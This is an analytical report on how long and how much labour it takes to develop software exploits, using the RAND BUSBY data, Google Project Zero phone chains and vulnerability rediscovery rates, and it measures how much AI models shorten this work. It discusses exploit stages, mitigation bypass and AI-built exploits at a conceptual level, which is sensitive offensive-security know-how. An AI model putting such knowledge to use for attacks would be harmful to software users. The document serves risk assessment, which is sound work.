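# How long it takes to develop a new exploit, and how much AI shortens it

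## The stages of exploit development and what each published time measures

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner forbids, such as handing over files or running a stranger's program. Criminals, intelligence agencies and hired security testers all use exploits, and writing a new one has long required scarce expertise. AI models can now do part of that work. The companies that train the models and the governments that oversee those companies have to judge how much AI helps attackers, so they need to know how long the work takes without it. Researchers have published times ranging from minutes to years. Two of these times can differ a thousandfold without contradiction because they are measured between different events.

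### Basic terms

Take an invented photo viewer, PixView, which sets aside memory for a caption of 200 characters and never checks how long the caption really is. A longer one spills into memory that the program needs for something else. The missing check is a vulnerability, a software flaw that weakens security. (Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A misspelled menu weakens nothing.)

A photo that crashes PixView when opened is a proof of concept, because it triggers the vulnerability without giving the sender control. It would be an exploit if it made PixView run the sender's own program. Much of the difficulty of turning a crash into an exploit comes from mitigations, which are built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. For example, many operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so the sender can't know in advance where anything is and may need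 a second vulnerability to find out.

Until PixView's maker releases a fix, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, and so is an exploit that relies on it. After the release, the vulnerability is called an N-day, though the exploit's code stays the same. An N-day is public and the vendor has fixed it, but it is still present on every computer that hasn't been updated.

Authors draw the line between the two in slightly different places. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, mostly treats a vulnerability as a zero-day until a fix is public. Greig (2026), in *Google*, uses the word for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. If PixView's maker has known about the caption flaw for two months without fixing it, an attack during those months involves a zero-day by the first definition but perhaps not by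 the second. The security firm Mandiant goes by the date of the patch and excludes products that have reached the end of their life, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024).

### From audit to deployment

Ablon and Bogart had unusual access to a private group that develops exploits, and they studied its records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They refer to the group by the cover name BUSBY and describe exploit development in six stages.

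| Stage | What the researcher starts with | What the researcher ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A program, as source code or in compiled form | A crash or other error worth a closer look |
| Triage | The crash | The piece of code that caused it |
| Trigger | The cause | A reliable way to set off the error: the proof of concept |
| Debug | One or more proofs of concept | A judgement of what control each could give, and a list of what is missing |
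| Exploit | The list, and any extra vulnerabilities needed | An exploit that works reliably on the required versions |
| Deployment | The exploit, and some knowledge of the target | Access to a real system |

The stages don't always happen in order. If a researcher discovers during debugging that the exploit is missing something it needs, they may have to go back to auditing for another vulnerability, so developing one exploit can require several searches.

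People who hunt bugs for a reward, or to help the vendor, often stop once they have a reliable trigger. Some teams, such as Google's Project Zero, go on to build full exploits to learn how serious a flaw is. But a count of reported vulnerabilities usually measures work that stopped before an exploit was built, and much of that work would never have produced one. When Ablon and Bogart asked researchers what share of crashes or triggered bugs turn out to be usefully exploitable, one said 0.5 to 1 percent, and another, whose search method avoided most of the useless ones, said up to 50 percent. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, still see a significant gap between a crash and a working exploit, because the exploit has to satisfy constraints from the whole surrounding system, including its defences. They add that checking a candidate exploit usually takes little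 effort even where building it is hard, which suits an AI agent that can try repeatedly.

When a vendor has published a fix for a vulnerability, making it an N-day, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, which replaces most of the audit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested this route with large language models. The paper notes that a real campaign also needs time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which are all part of deployment. An exploit that worked every time in the laboratory may also fail during deployment, on a busy network or a machine with different language settings.

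### Five clocks

In the PixView example, a private team starts looking for flaws on 3 March 2025, finds the caption flaw in May and has a working exploit in June. Nearly a year later, an outside researcher finds and reports the same flaw, and the maker publishes the flaw and a fix on the same day. A criminal group that has never heard of the private team then studies the fix and attacks.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
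|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 3 March 2025: the team starts looking | 12 May 2025: it finds the exploitable flaw | 70 days |
| Development time | 12 May 2025: the team has the flaw | 11 June 2025: its exploit fully works | 30 days |
| Lifetime | 12 May 2025: private discovery | 12 May 2026: public disclosure | 365 days |
| Time-to-exploit | 12 May 2026: public disclosure | 1 June 2026: first known attack | 20 days |
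| Patch gap | 12 May 2026: the fix is public | 10 August 2026: half of all installations have it | 90 days |

The criminals needed at most 20 days to build their exploit from the fix, while the private team needed 30 days without a fix. Neither time can be substituted for the other, and neither reflects the 70 days of searching.

The line between search and development is unclear even with good records, because nobody knows for certain that a vulnerability is exploitable until late in the work. Ablon and Bogart count development time from the day the team judged a vulnerability worth a full exploit. When the records lacked that date, they sometimes used the day a rough proof of concept existed, which excludes the triage and trigger stages. When the records gave only a month, they used its first day, which can lengthen the measured time by as much as 30 days. They measured calendar time, which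 can include months when an unfinished exploit was set aside until a customer asked for it. They had no data on search time, but researchers told them it is generally longer than development time.

Lifetime ends when an outsider makes the flaw public. It continues if an outsider finds the flaw and keeps quiet, so a long lifetime does not prove that the vulnerability was hard to find. Lifetime is also unrelated to how long the exploit took to write.

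Time-to-exploit is the easiest of the five to mistake for development time. If an investigator later found traces of an attack on PixView from 22 April 2026 that used the private team's exploit, time-to-exploit would drop from 20 days to −20, even though the exploit had been ready for ten months and its development time hadn't changed. Google's real average fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and a development time can't be negative. Attackers may be building exploits faster or using ready-made ones against victims sooner. The sample may also include more attacks that began before disclosure, each of which adds a negative number to the average, or investigators may have become better at noticing those early attacks. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation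 timelines* raises this last possibility about Mandiant's data for 2023. Mandiant found no consistent link in that data between the public release of an exploit and the timing of its use in attacks, although a public exploit should bring attacks forward if development is the main thing holding attackers back.

Two figures for time-to-exploit can also disagree. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, covers data from the security company Rapid7. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days. Heaton measures up to the date when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which can be long after the first attack. CISA opened the catalogue in late 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 has a gap of six years or more even if attackers exploited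 it immediately. Investigators do not always have a better date to use. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, first attacks often go unreported or are dated only to a month or quarter.

Studies of the patch gap stop counting at different points. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues counted from the appearance of a fix in the public source code to the release of the version containing it, and found a median of 19 days. That count ends when users can first get the fix, so even those who update immediately are exposed for the whole period. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It makes sense to compare the patch gap with development time, because an N-day attacker still has victims left if development time is shorter, as the PixView criminals did.

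### Attempts that never finish

Each of these times is measured up to a particular event, which may not happen before observation stops. Suppose a tester gives someone 40 hours to exploit each of 20 vulnerabilities, and they succeed on eight, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 24 and 28 hours. The other twelve attempts are censored, meaning that observation stopped before they produced an exploit.

The eight successful attempts took a median of 13.5 hours. The median time for the task is the time by which half of all attempts, ten out of 20, have succeeded. Only eight had succeeded by hour 40, so that median is longer than 40 hours. It may not exist if the person could never exploit most of these vulnerabilities.

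Leaving out the failures can make a stronger attacker look weaker. Suppose a second person solves the same eight in the same times, and then four more after 30, 32, 35 and 38 hours. The median of the successes rises from 13.5 hours to 22, even though the second person solved more. Counting the failures ranks the two correctly, because the second person had solved half the set by hour 32 and the first never solved half.

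The usual tool for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimate,

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $S(t)$ is the estimated share of cases still open at time $t$, $d_i$ is the number that end at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before. For the first person $S$ falls to 12/20, or 0.6, at hour 28 and stays there. The median is the point where $S$ reaches 0.5.

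Ablon and Bogart used the method for lifetimes, because many of BUSBY's vulnerabilities were still secret when their data ended in March 2016. The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as the others, which is often doubtful for exploit development. About 14 percent of BUSBY's entries stopped at a proof of concept. Roughly half of those stopped because the exploit needed a missing capability or condition. The rest stopped because the researchers already had plenty of exploits for that software, which has little to do with difficulty. BUSBY's median development time, 22 days, covers finished exploits only. Including the unfinished ones would probably change the median little. If the whole 14 percent counted as never finishing, the median would move to about the 58th percentile of the finished exploits, which is still within a month.

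Leaving out failed attempts distorts a median time much more when over half the attempts fail. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. The model produced 14 proofs of concept, 13 of them within 40 minutes, so the median time to a proof of concept was under 40 minutes. It produced eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, but eight is less than half of 18, so there is no median time to an exploit for the full set. Only the 14 targets with a proof of concept went on to the exploit stage, and counting only those does give a median, because eight is more than half of 14. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, the model also built eight full exploits, so there is no median time to an exploit for that whole set either.

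### Questions for any published time

Before using a published time, a reader needs to know when timing started and stopped, which targets it covers, what the person or model had at the start, and whether it includes failed attempts. For example, the most striking figure in the Firefox test, just under an hour, is the time to the first working exploit.

The reported hour measures development time, starting from a patch. Xiao and colleagues added the model's fastest time from patch to proof of concept and its fastest time from proof of concept to exploit. Each was the best of three trials, so a single run would probably take longer. The target was a standalone build of the JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser. The model started with the public change to the source code, the name of the component, a severity rating, and test builds from before and after the fix. It did not have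 the advisory or the original reporter's crashing input. The hour was the fastest success among 18 targets, ten of which yielded no exploit before the budget ran out. The budget was three million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per trial, so the time allowed could vary between attempts.

BUSBY's 22 days is the median calendar time, including idle days, that the team took to make an exploit reliable enough to deliver to a customer. It covers only finished exploits, for zero-days that the team had found or bought and had chosen itself. The one-hour figure is the fastest case, not a median. Dividing 22 days by one hour gives a speed-up of more than 500, but that ratio is meaningless because the two times measure different things.

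## Setting a human baseline for time and labour

A human baseline is the time, cost and success rate of people doing a task without AI. BUSBY's records are a good place to start because professionals wrote the exploits in them between 2002 and 2016, before language models could help. But anyone who uses only the 22-day median from those records will underestimate how much exploits vary and what they cost.

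### BUSBY's development times

Ablon and Bogart had usable dates for 159 of the 207 exploits. The quickest took one day to develop, the slowest took 955 days, and most took between 6 and 37 days. About 31 percent were ready within a week and 71 percent within 31 days, while 10 percent took more than 90 days.

The slow exploits pull the mean well above the median. Ablon and Bogart don't give a mean, but their histogram allows a rough estimate. Assigning each exploit the midpoint of its ten-day band, and the slowest ones the shortest times that fit the published details, gives a mean of about 45 days or more. A typical exploit took three weeks, but a manager who allowed three weeks for each of twenty exploits would probably finish only about half of them in time.

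Some of the slow exploits were hard to write. The two slowest, which took about two years and two and a half years, both attacked Windows over a network and had reliability problems. One repeatedly worked in the laboratory but failed on real systems. Other exploits needed several vulnerabilities chained together, or had to work on many versions of a product because a customer wanted that. But the times also include idle months, for example while BUSBY waited for a vendor to fix an unrelated bug that was blocking the exploit. The dates alone don't show how much of a long delay was work, so the longest times are weak evidence of difficulty.

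Of the 16 exploits that took more than 90 days, 11 were for Windows and nine relied on memory corruption, the kind of flaw in the PixView example. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that was reliably associated with a long or short development time. But their 159 exploits were spread over dozens of products and flaw types, with only a few cases of each, so they could have missed a real pattern.

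*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* suggests that BUSBY was often fast because its people repeatedly attacked the same kinds of software. An iPhone specialist can reuse tested components from earlier exploits, which a newcomer to iPhones would have to build first.

### Search time

BUSBY's data didn't include search times, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals with experience of exploit development. Their answers ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about a month. One company said its searches rarely took more than two months. Searching an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else, often took at least three to four weeks of reading code.

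Preparation takes up much of the time. Many researchers use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Setting up a fuzzer for a particular program is slow. Once running, it may find a flaw within seconds, but usually a shallow one that other people's fuzzers will find too. Reading the code by hand finds deeper flaws, but takes days, weeks or sometimes months.

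These answers also depend on when people give up. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that they typically look at a product for a week to a month. If they find nothing, they drop it for a while or hand it to a colleague. After two or three attempts, lasting at most about three months in total, they move on. They may search for longer if someone is willing to pay. A customer may fund half a year of searching, and one group had spent 18 months on a product that its company's business depended on.

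So the three-month upper end is partly a business decision. A team that always stops at three months will never record a six-month search, even if many of its targets would have needed one. "About a month" is best read as the usual length of a search that a team thought was worth paying for, including some that found nothing.

### The labour in one exploit

Ablon and Bogart turned these times into a minimum labour cost. They took a developer's salary of $150,000, added 40 percent for the employer's overheads and divided by 261 working days a year, which gives about $805 a day. Thirty calendar days of searching are 21.45 working days, and 22 days of development are 15.73. In dollars:

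$$\frac{150{,}000 \times 1.4}{261} \times (21.45 + 15.73) \approx 29{,}915$$

The salary was fairly generous for 2017, when one developer said experienced colleagues earned $120,000 to $140,000 and juniors nearer $50,000. But the total leaves out test equipment, devices and office space. It also combines the average search time with the median development time, although a budget has to cover the average of both. Using the average development time of 45 days instead of the median of 22 raises the total to about $43,000. Some of those 45 days were idle and cost nothing, so the right figure for development is probably in between.

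The largest omission, which Ablon and Bogart point out themselves, is failure. Their sum is right only if every search finds an exploitable flaw. If one month-long search in two succeeds, a team needs two searches on average for each find, and the expected search time doubles. More generally,

$$C = w \left( \frac{S}{p} + D \right)$$

where $C$ is the expected labour cost of an exploit, $w$ is the cost of a working day, $S$ is the length of a search in working days, $p$ is the share of searches that succeed, and $D$ is the development time in working days. The formula treats failed searches as no shorter than successful ones, and treats the chance of success as the same each time.

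| Searches that succeed | Working days per exploit | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | $29,900 |
| One in two | 59 | $47,200 |
| One in four | 102 | $81,700 |
| One in ten | 230 | $185,200 |

Nobody has published a success rate for searches, but a researcher's yearly output can be used instead because it already reflects failed searches and abandoned exploits. One team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers produces about four fully working exploits a year. At the same salary and overheads, each exploit takes 65 working days and costs $52,500, which fits the formula if slightly under half of searches succeed.

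BUSBY's own output appears to have been lower. Ablon and Bogart list 204 exploits by 21 researchers, whose recorded careers at the firm averaged 3.85 years. That is about 2.5 exploits per researcher per year, or $83,000 per exploit. The estimate is rough because BUSBY withheld some exploits and a recorded career runs only from a researcher's first dated result to their last. The researchers may also have spent time on other work, such as keeping old exploits running on new software versions.

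Still, both checks point the same way. For a professional team at 2017 salaries, $50,000 to $85,000 is a more believable labour cost per exploit than $30,000. (The price an exploit sells for is another matter, because it also depends on demand.)

### Objections to the 22-day median

When the median was published, Craig Young, a researcher at the security company Tripwire, told Information Security Buzz that it was "incredibly misleading" because vulnerabilities differ so much. Many of the flaws he had found in consumer devices took only minutes to exploit. Exploiting memory corruption in a browser, document reader or smartphone could take months, and on a modern system an exploit often needs more than one vulnerability.

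The mix of exploits in the data supports Young. According to a breakdown in Ablon's conference slides, 55 of the 207 exploits were for Microsoft products, 39 for Linux and 14 for Apple, with the rest spread over many smaller vendors. Only 25 were "client-side" exploits, which attack a program such as a browser or document reader when its user opens something. Another 76 were "local" exploits, which require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. A median over this mixture is a poor guide to how long browser or phone exploits take. It would also be lower if BUSBY had worked on more home routers, even if no one had become faster at developing exploits.

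How the exploits were selected matters more than Young's other complaint, that some 200 vulnerabilities are a tiny share of those found each year. A sample of 159 is large enough to give a decent median for BUSBY, but ten times as many exploits from the same firm would have the same bias. BUSBY chose its own targets, removed 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive, and held back others from 2014 to 2016. If the withheld exploits were the most valuable, they may also have been the slowest to write, but outsiders can't check. The company Risk Based Security, in a post now on Flashpoint's website, objected that a closed dataset makes the findings impossible to validate, and Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, called the data small and "potentially idiosyncratic". Both were writing mainly about how often others rediscover a vulnerability, but the criticism applies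 equally to development times.

Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that they had one source, that some dates came from developers' memories, and that their results apply only to similar collections of exploits. But they think BUSBY's collection resembles what a sophisticated state would hold, partly because some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states. The collection is therefore a reasonable baseline for an expert team choosing its own targets, but a poor one for a criminal who needs a way into one particular product.

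The age of the data is harder to allow for. Defences improved a lot between 2002 and 2016, but Ablon and Bogart found that the time to exploit memory corruption did not change. This may be because developers switched targets. Before about 2007, most attacked the stack, a simple and orderly region of memory. When vendors protected it, developers switched to the heap, which is messier but had fewer protections at the time. Developers who can move to the weakest target will keep finishing exploits in about three weeks, even as many individual targets become harder or impossible to exploit. So the steady median isn't evidence that the defences failed, or a measure of how long it takes to exploit a well-defended target today.

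### Newer timings for phones and browsers

The best recent figures for a phone come from Google Project Zero (2026), which broke into a Pixel 9 without its owner touching anything and described in January how long each part had taken. The attack used two flaws, one in Dolby software that decodes incoming audio messages and one in a hardware driver called BigWave.

One researcher found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation. Another found the driver flaw in less than one day, using an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to write. The team had also looked at other audio decoders, with mixed results. Quoting only the two days leaves out most of the search, although much of the preparation would carry over to the next one.

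Exploiting the flaws took longer. Google Project Zero estimates eight person-weeks for the Dolby flaw and three weeks to reach a basic working attack on the driver. Including preparation, the whole chain took around 18 weeks of work, which costs about $72,000 in labour at Ablon and Bogart's daily rate. The team was surprised at how small the investment was.

The phone was also less well defended than it should have been. The decoder lacked a filter on which operating system functions it could call, although Android's published code includes one. Google Project Zero thinks the filter would have added at least a person-month. The phone was supposed to place its kernel at an unpredictable address, but this protection did not work. If it had, the driver exploit would have taken about six weeks longer. Together the two protections would have nearly doubled the 11 weeks of exploit development.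 These figures are estimates by people who had just done the work, but few sources give any figure for how much time a single mitigation adds to an attacker's work.

The team says that with six more weeks to spend on the driver, it might not have pursued that flaw. The team has so far failed to exploit the Dolby flaw on Macs and iPhones because Apple's version includes an extra memory check. BUSBY's median leaves out cases like these.

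The driver's three weeks almost exactly match BUSBY's median. The decoder's eight weeks are longer than about four in five of BUSBY's exploits took, and with the missing filter in place, that share would have been closer to nine in ten. BUSBY's times include idle days, so the real difference is probably larger. Even so, the time needed to exploit a single flaw in a modern phone can fall within the normal range for 2016.

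Some exploits take much less time. In May, Google Project Zero (2026) reported a flaw in the Pixel 10 for which a full exploit, with control of the kernel, took less than a day to write. The flaw gave direct access to the memory that holds the kernel, which is always at the same address on Pixel phones. The Pixel 10 is generally a hardened target, but this exploit had to bypass almost none of its protections.

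For browsers, estimates of development time are more often opinions than measurements. In 2026, the security company Calif built an attack on Google's Chrome browser from five vulnerabilities, with AI doing much of the work. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* estimates that the same work used to take top firms six months to a year, from first discovery to a reliable exploit, with people working more or less full-time. Calif gives no team size, so the estimate can't be converted into person-months. It may be right, but it deserves a wide margin of error because it comes from people who were impressed by how much faster they had worked.

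Esage (2026), a specialist in this work, spent several full-time weeks on Chrome, found flaws in different parts of it and wrote exploits. That is much faster than Calif's estimate suggests, though separate exploits are less work than one chain that runs reliably from start to finish.

Less experienced people have also built browser chains, under easier conditions. OUYA77 (2026), in *[Wipeload Step 1.] One Day, phishing mail comes to me (EN)*, describes a group of four with day jobs who planned to build two complete attacks on Chrome in four months. They started in February and finished by mid-April. Nearly all the flaws they used were already public, with detailed write-ups by other researchers, and the first chain attacked a version of Chrome from 2018. The group spent February and March studying and reproducing earlier exploits, so they took roughly ten weeks to learn to follow published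 work. This shows very little about how long they would need for a new flaw in the current browser.

A complete takeover of a hardened browser or phone probably takes longer to develop now than it used to. Attackers usually need several flaws, and the published figures are in months. For a single flaw the evidence is mixed, because the time depends heavily on which protections are present and working where the flaw is. No one has timed similar people on similar targets in 2016 and 2026, and it would be hard to start now because a timing from 2026 may well include help from AI even if the author doesn't mention it. Anyone collecting new human times therefore has to record what tools people used.

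### Choosing a baseline

The first choice is the target. These figures are for experienced people, except that the group in the contest may have been mixed.

| Target | Finding the flaws | Building the exploit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple devices and industrial software | About ten flaws in two days, at one contest | Minutes for the easiest flaws | Practitioners quoted by Information Security Buzz |
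| Mixed desktop and server software | About a month per search, not counting failures | Median 22 days, mean about 45 or more | Ablon and Bogart |
| Phone driver, leading to the kernel | Less than a day, after four weeks of building a tool | Three weeks, or about nine with working address protection | Google Project Zero |
| Phone, with no action by its owner | Less than three days, after about seven weeks of preparation | 11 weeks, or 21 and more with the missing protections | Google Project Zero |
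| Browser, several flaws in one chain | Included in the next column | Half a year to a year, team size unknown | Estimate by Calif |

Every row except BUSBY's depends on one project or a few people's judgement. It is safer to treat these figures as rough estimates, and to check whether a conclusion would still hold if the true figure were half or double.

The human baseline should also start from the same point as the attacker. If the attacker begins with a vendor's fix, the baseline should count only development time, preferably from people who also began with a fix. If the attacker begins with nothing, the baseline should include time spent on failed searches. It should also include the work of building tools if the attacker is a new group, but not if the attacker is a team that already has them.

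Skill is harder to adjust for because experts vary so much. Three of BUSBY's researchers wrote 92 of the 204 exploits, and six others wrote one each. Ablon and Bogart compare the work to cooking, where many people can follow a recipe but far fewer can invent a good dish from new ingredients. BUSBY's times and output are a fair guide for a state agency or a commercial exploit firm. OUYA77's ten weeks are a guide to how long a competent group with little experience would take to reproduce published attacks on old software. Anything new would take such a group longer.

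No source here times untrained people trying to write a new exploit for a current phone or browser, and most of them would probably never finish. Multiplying an expert's time by five or ten would assume that they all finish eventually. A baseline for beginners should instead record the share who succeed within a stated time limit, for example none out of 20 people after 200 hours each, with all 20 attempts counted as censored.

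## Estimating how often others find the same vulnerability

A baseline for time and labour shows how much work one exploit takes, but that exploit may stay secret for a week or for ten years. It loses much of its value when someone else finds the same flaw and reports it, because the vendor can then release a fix. The chance that someone else will find the flaw also affects how much AI adds. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw gains a few weeks if other people would have reported it within a month, but far more if nobody else would have found it for seven years.

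Published rediscovery rates range from under 1 percent to 40 percent, mostly because studies cover different periods and differ in whose discoveries they count.

### Duplicate reports to vendors

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many vulnerabilities that two people will rarely find the same one. If he was right, reporting flaws does little good, because attackers would probably never have found the same flaws. Ozment tested this in the 2005 paper *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins, where Microsoft sometimes credits more than one finder for the same vulnerability. Ozment confirmed from emails and the finders' own publications that they had worked independently.

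Later researchers used vendors' bug trackers, which record every report. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered mostly high- and critical-severity flaws in four products. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covered flaws of all severities in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

| Source | Software | Sample | Share found again |
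|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 14 of 182 vulnerabilities | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 195 of 1,798 vulnerabilities | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 400 to 500 vulnerabilities | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 77 of 352 vulnerabilities | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2 of 57 vulnerabilities | 3.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8,152 reports | 8.6% |
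| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 3,002 reports | 9.3% |

Across all four products, Herr and colleagues found a corrected rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent. The first version of their paper, from July 2017, relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's tracker, but some of those duplicates came from one person reporting a flaw twice, or from Google's automated fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, filing the same flaw repeatedly. In October they published a version with hand-checked records, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They still counted flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, since attackers can run fuzzers too.

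The rate also depends on what is counted. Ozment's figure of 7.7 percent excludes 106 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited nobody, probably because it found them itself or learned of them from public posts. Including them would cut it to 4.9 percent. Counting reports instead of vulnerabilities raises the rate. Chromium's tracker has about 18 duplicates for every 100 original reports, roughly twice the share of vulnerabilities found again, partly because a flaw reported by ten people produces nine duplicates but counts as only one vulnerability found again.

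All three studies miss most discoveries made after a fix is public, because few people report a flaw that is already public. In Ozment's 14 cases, the fix came 43 to 758 days after the first report, with a median of about 110 days. So these rates cover the time the vendor took to release a fix, which was often only a few months.

Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. One cause is that researchers look for flaws where others have recently found them. Several of the Android duplicates involve Stagefright, a media library that drew attention after researchers revealed a serious flaw in it in 2015.

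To compare these rates with a yearly one, we need to know what would happen if the vendor didn't fix the flaw for a year. Atefi and colleagues fitted curves that allow a rough answer. For stable releases of Chromium, the chance that someone finds a still-unfixed flaw again in week $w$ is about $0.02\,w^{-0.6}$, which is 2 percent in the first week and 0.5 percent in the tenth. Adding up a year gives

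$$\sum_{w=1}^{52} 0.02\,w^{-0.6} \approx 0.20$$

or about one repeat find for every five flaws. The Firefox curve gives almost the same total. Both sums are rough, because Atefi and colleagues plotted only the first 13 weeks and rounded the coefficients heavily. Anything from 10 to 30 percent would be consistent with the curves.

The rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are looking. Chromium's stable releases, which the public uses, had 1,297 outside reporters, compared with 198 for its development releases, which are used mainly by testers. Flaws in stable releases also stayed open for an average of 81 days, compared with 12 for those in development releases. Yet their rediscovery rate was only about twice as high (8.6 percent against 4.3), which suggests that the flaws left in stable releases are harder to find.

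### A private stock compared with public disclosures

BUSBY did not report most of its flaws to vendors, so Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in BUSBY's stock became public. The median rate was 5.76 percent a year and 0.87 percent per 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, the rate was 40 percent.

These rates and the vendors' duplicates describe different events. A duplicate means two people reported the same flaw. Many of those people hunt for bounties, which vendors pay for reports, and they look in similar places with similar tools. A loss from BUSBY's stock means a flaw found by a professional attack team later became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two groups may look for different flaws and use different methods, which would keep the overlap small.

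Atefi and colleagues found some support for this. They identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws attackers had exploited, and compared them with outsiders' reports. In Firefox, the component attackers had exploited most often appeared fairly rarely in those reports. The comparison is weak because it includes so few exploited flaws, but it is a reason not to apply a bounty programme's duplicate rate directly to an attacker's stock of vulnerabilities.

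Neither kind of study shows how often two attackers hold the same flaw, because attackers don't report the flaws they hold. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that, less than once a year, others found a flaw the team knew about. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency, in which one of five serious vulnerabilities was already known from earlier attacks, but nobody outside the agency knows how those five compare with the others it holds.

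The 40 percent figure is the share of exploits whose flaws were public by March 2016. It is based on all 207 exploits, including recent ones whose flaws outsiders had had little time to find. It also seems to include eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself. Without those, the share is 75 of 207, or 36 percent.

### How long a private vulnerability lasts

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 exploits with known discovery dates, whose flaws were either still secret or had been made public by someone else. Outsiders had made 63 of the flaws public by the time the data ended. Ablon and Bogart's table of losses by age implies that the 127 flaws had spent a combined total of about 434 years in secret. Dividing 63 by 434 gives a hazard of 0.145 a year, which is the rate at which flaws that are still secret become public.

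If the hazard never changes, the share still secret after $t$ years is $e^{-0.145t}$. The mean lifetime is then

$$\frac{1}{0.145} \approx 6.9 \text{ years}$$

and the share lost in the first year is

$$1 - e^{-0.145} \approx 13.5\%$$

The actual losses were different, especially at the start.

| Year after discovery | Still secret at the start | Became public | Predicted at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
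| First | 127 | 26 | 17 |
| Second | 96 | 10 | 13 |
| Third | 79 | 8 | 11 |
| Fourth | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 | 7 |

(The starting numbers fall by more than the losses because some cases were censored.)

In the first year, 20.5 percent of the flaws became public, 1.5 times the predicted share. Ablon and Bogart noticed their models overestimated survival in the first two years, but considered the hazard close enough to constant given the wide margins of error. Splitting the data after one year gives a hazard of about 0.23 in the first year and 0.115 afterwards. Because the sample is small, chance could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

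The hazard can fall even if no individual flaw gets harder to find as it ages. If some flaws are easier to find than others, outsiders find the easy ones early, and hard ones make up a growing share of those left. An attacker who has just found a flaw should therefore expect about a one-in-five chance of losing it within a year, while a flaw that has survived its first year would last nearly nine more years on average. The nine-year figure is shaky because only seven of the flaws were still under observation after eight years.

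The same study also gives a rate of 5.76 percent a year, which differs from the 13.5 and 20.5 percent because it has a different denominator. For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of BUSBY's entire stock that became public. The stock included old flaws as well as new ones, flaws in abandoned products, flaws that had disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code, and flaws whose status was unclear. In a typical year, only about 48 percent of the stock was clearly still secret and in a current product. Counting only those flaws and the newly public ones raises the yearly loss to about 11 percent, which is close to the rate for flaws past their first year.

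The 5.76 percent is also a median over calendar years, so it gives no extra weight to bad years. Medians over shorter periods understate the risk even more. The 90-day rate of 0.87 percent, multiplied by four, gives only 3.5 percent a year, and the median for 30-day periods is zero, although flaws did become public in some months. For a newly found flaw, 20 percent is a better estimate of the risk in the first year. The 5.76 percent describes a mixed collection like BUSBY's, in which many items could no longer be lost by becoming public.

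An exploit can also stop working without anyone finding the flaw. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the vendor changed the code for other reasons. The 6.9-year figure excludes these cases, so the useful life of an exploit against up-to-date software is shorter. But it also excludes flaws in abandoned products, which no vendor will ever fix.

Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw or software that reliably lasted longer than others, though 63 losses are too few to rule out moderate differences.

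### Duplicate finds by AI

All these figures predate the wide use of AI for finding vulnerabilities. Ozment suggested that shared tools cause rediscovery, and many people now use the same popular language models.

The clearest evidence of a change comes from people who maintain open-source software. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By spring 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicate reports, which Tarreau said had never happened before, now arrived daily.

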